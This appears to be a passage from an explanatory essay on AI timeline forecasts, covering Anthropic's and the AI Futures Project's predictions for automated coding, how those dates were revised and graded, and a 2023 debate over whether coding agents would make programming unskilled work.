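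Anthropic has also predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* describes this as unlikely. It also says it would have been better if the company had made more precise predictions, including some for earlier dates, so that outsiders could check its progress.

The AI Futures Project grades its own predictions. AI 2027, published in April 2025, predicted fully autonomous coding in 2027. By the end of that year, Kokotajlo said progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario, as quoted in The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'*, and his median for an automated coder moved to late 2029. In April 2026 it moved up to mid-2028, and the November forecast of an AI researcher implies 2027 again. The group has been willing to revise its forecasts in both directions, but a date that moves by two years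 and back within 12 months is a poor basis for choosing a career.

The group's grades for the scenario depend on what it measures. An early assessment found that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's speed. Second Thoughts objected that this figure mainly reflected benchmark scores and data centres, and that uplift, the measure closest to replacing programmers, was at only 17% of the predicted level. A reply pointed out that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction. By August the group estimated the overall speed at 70% to 90% of the scenario's, and in November it calculated that the speed-up due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario.

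Forecasters have also been too cautious. In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, the median researcher expected AI to be able to write short Python programs, for tasks such as sorting a list, in about eight years. OpenAI's Codex could do this in 2021, three years early. Predictions of human-level AI have a worse record. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that it would arrive in 2010, then revised the date to 2040 in 1999.

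In early 2023, when people were sharing the first demonstrations of GPT-4, two participants in an online discussion disagreed about whether programming would become unskilled work. One expected AI systems to turn a plain request into a design, write the tests, build the program and repair it until it passed, while people became "AI shepherds". The other thought a competent person would still have to find the bugs, and that very few people could describe a complicated routing problem precisely enough for a machine to solve it.

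Coding agents now go through almost exactly those steps. But the optimist relied on the AI system's own tests to catch errors of meaning, and TestSuiteBench found that this is still a weak point. The sceptic had accepted that AI could soon build a standard online shop without anyone reading the code. Neither said how complicated the program would be, how often it could fail or by what year, so both could conclude from the agents of 2026 that they had been right.
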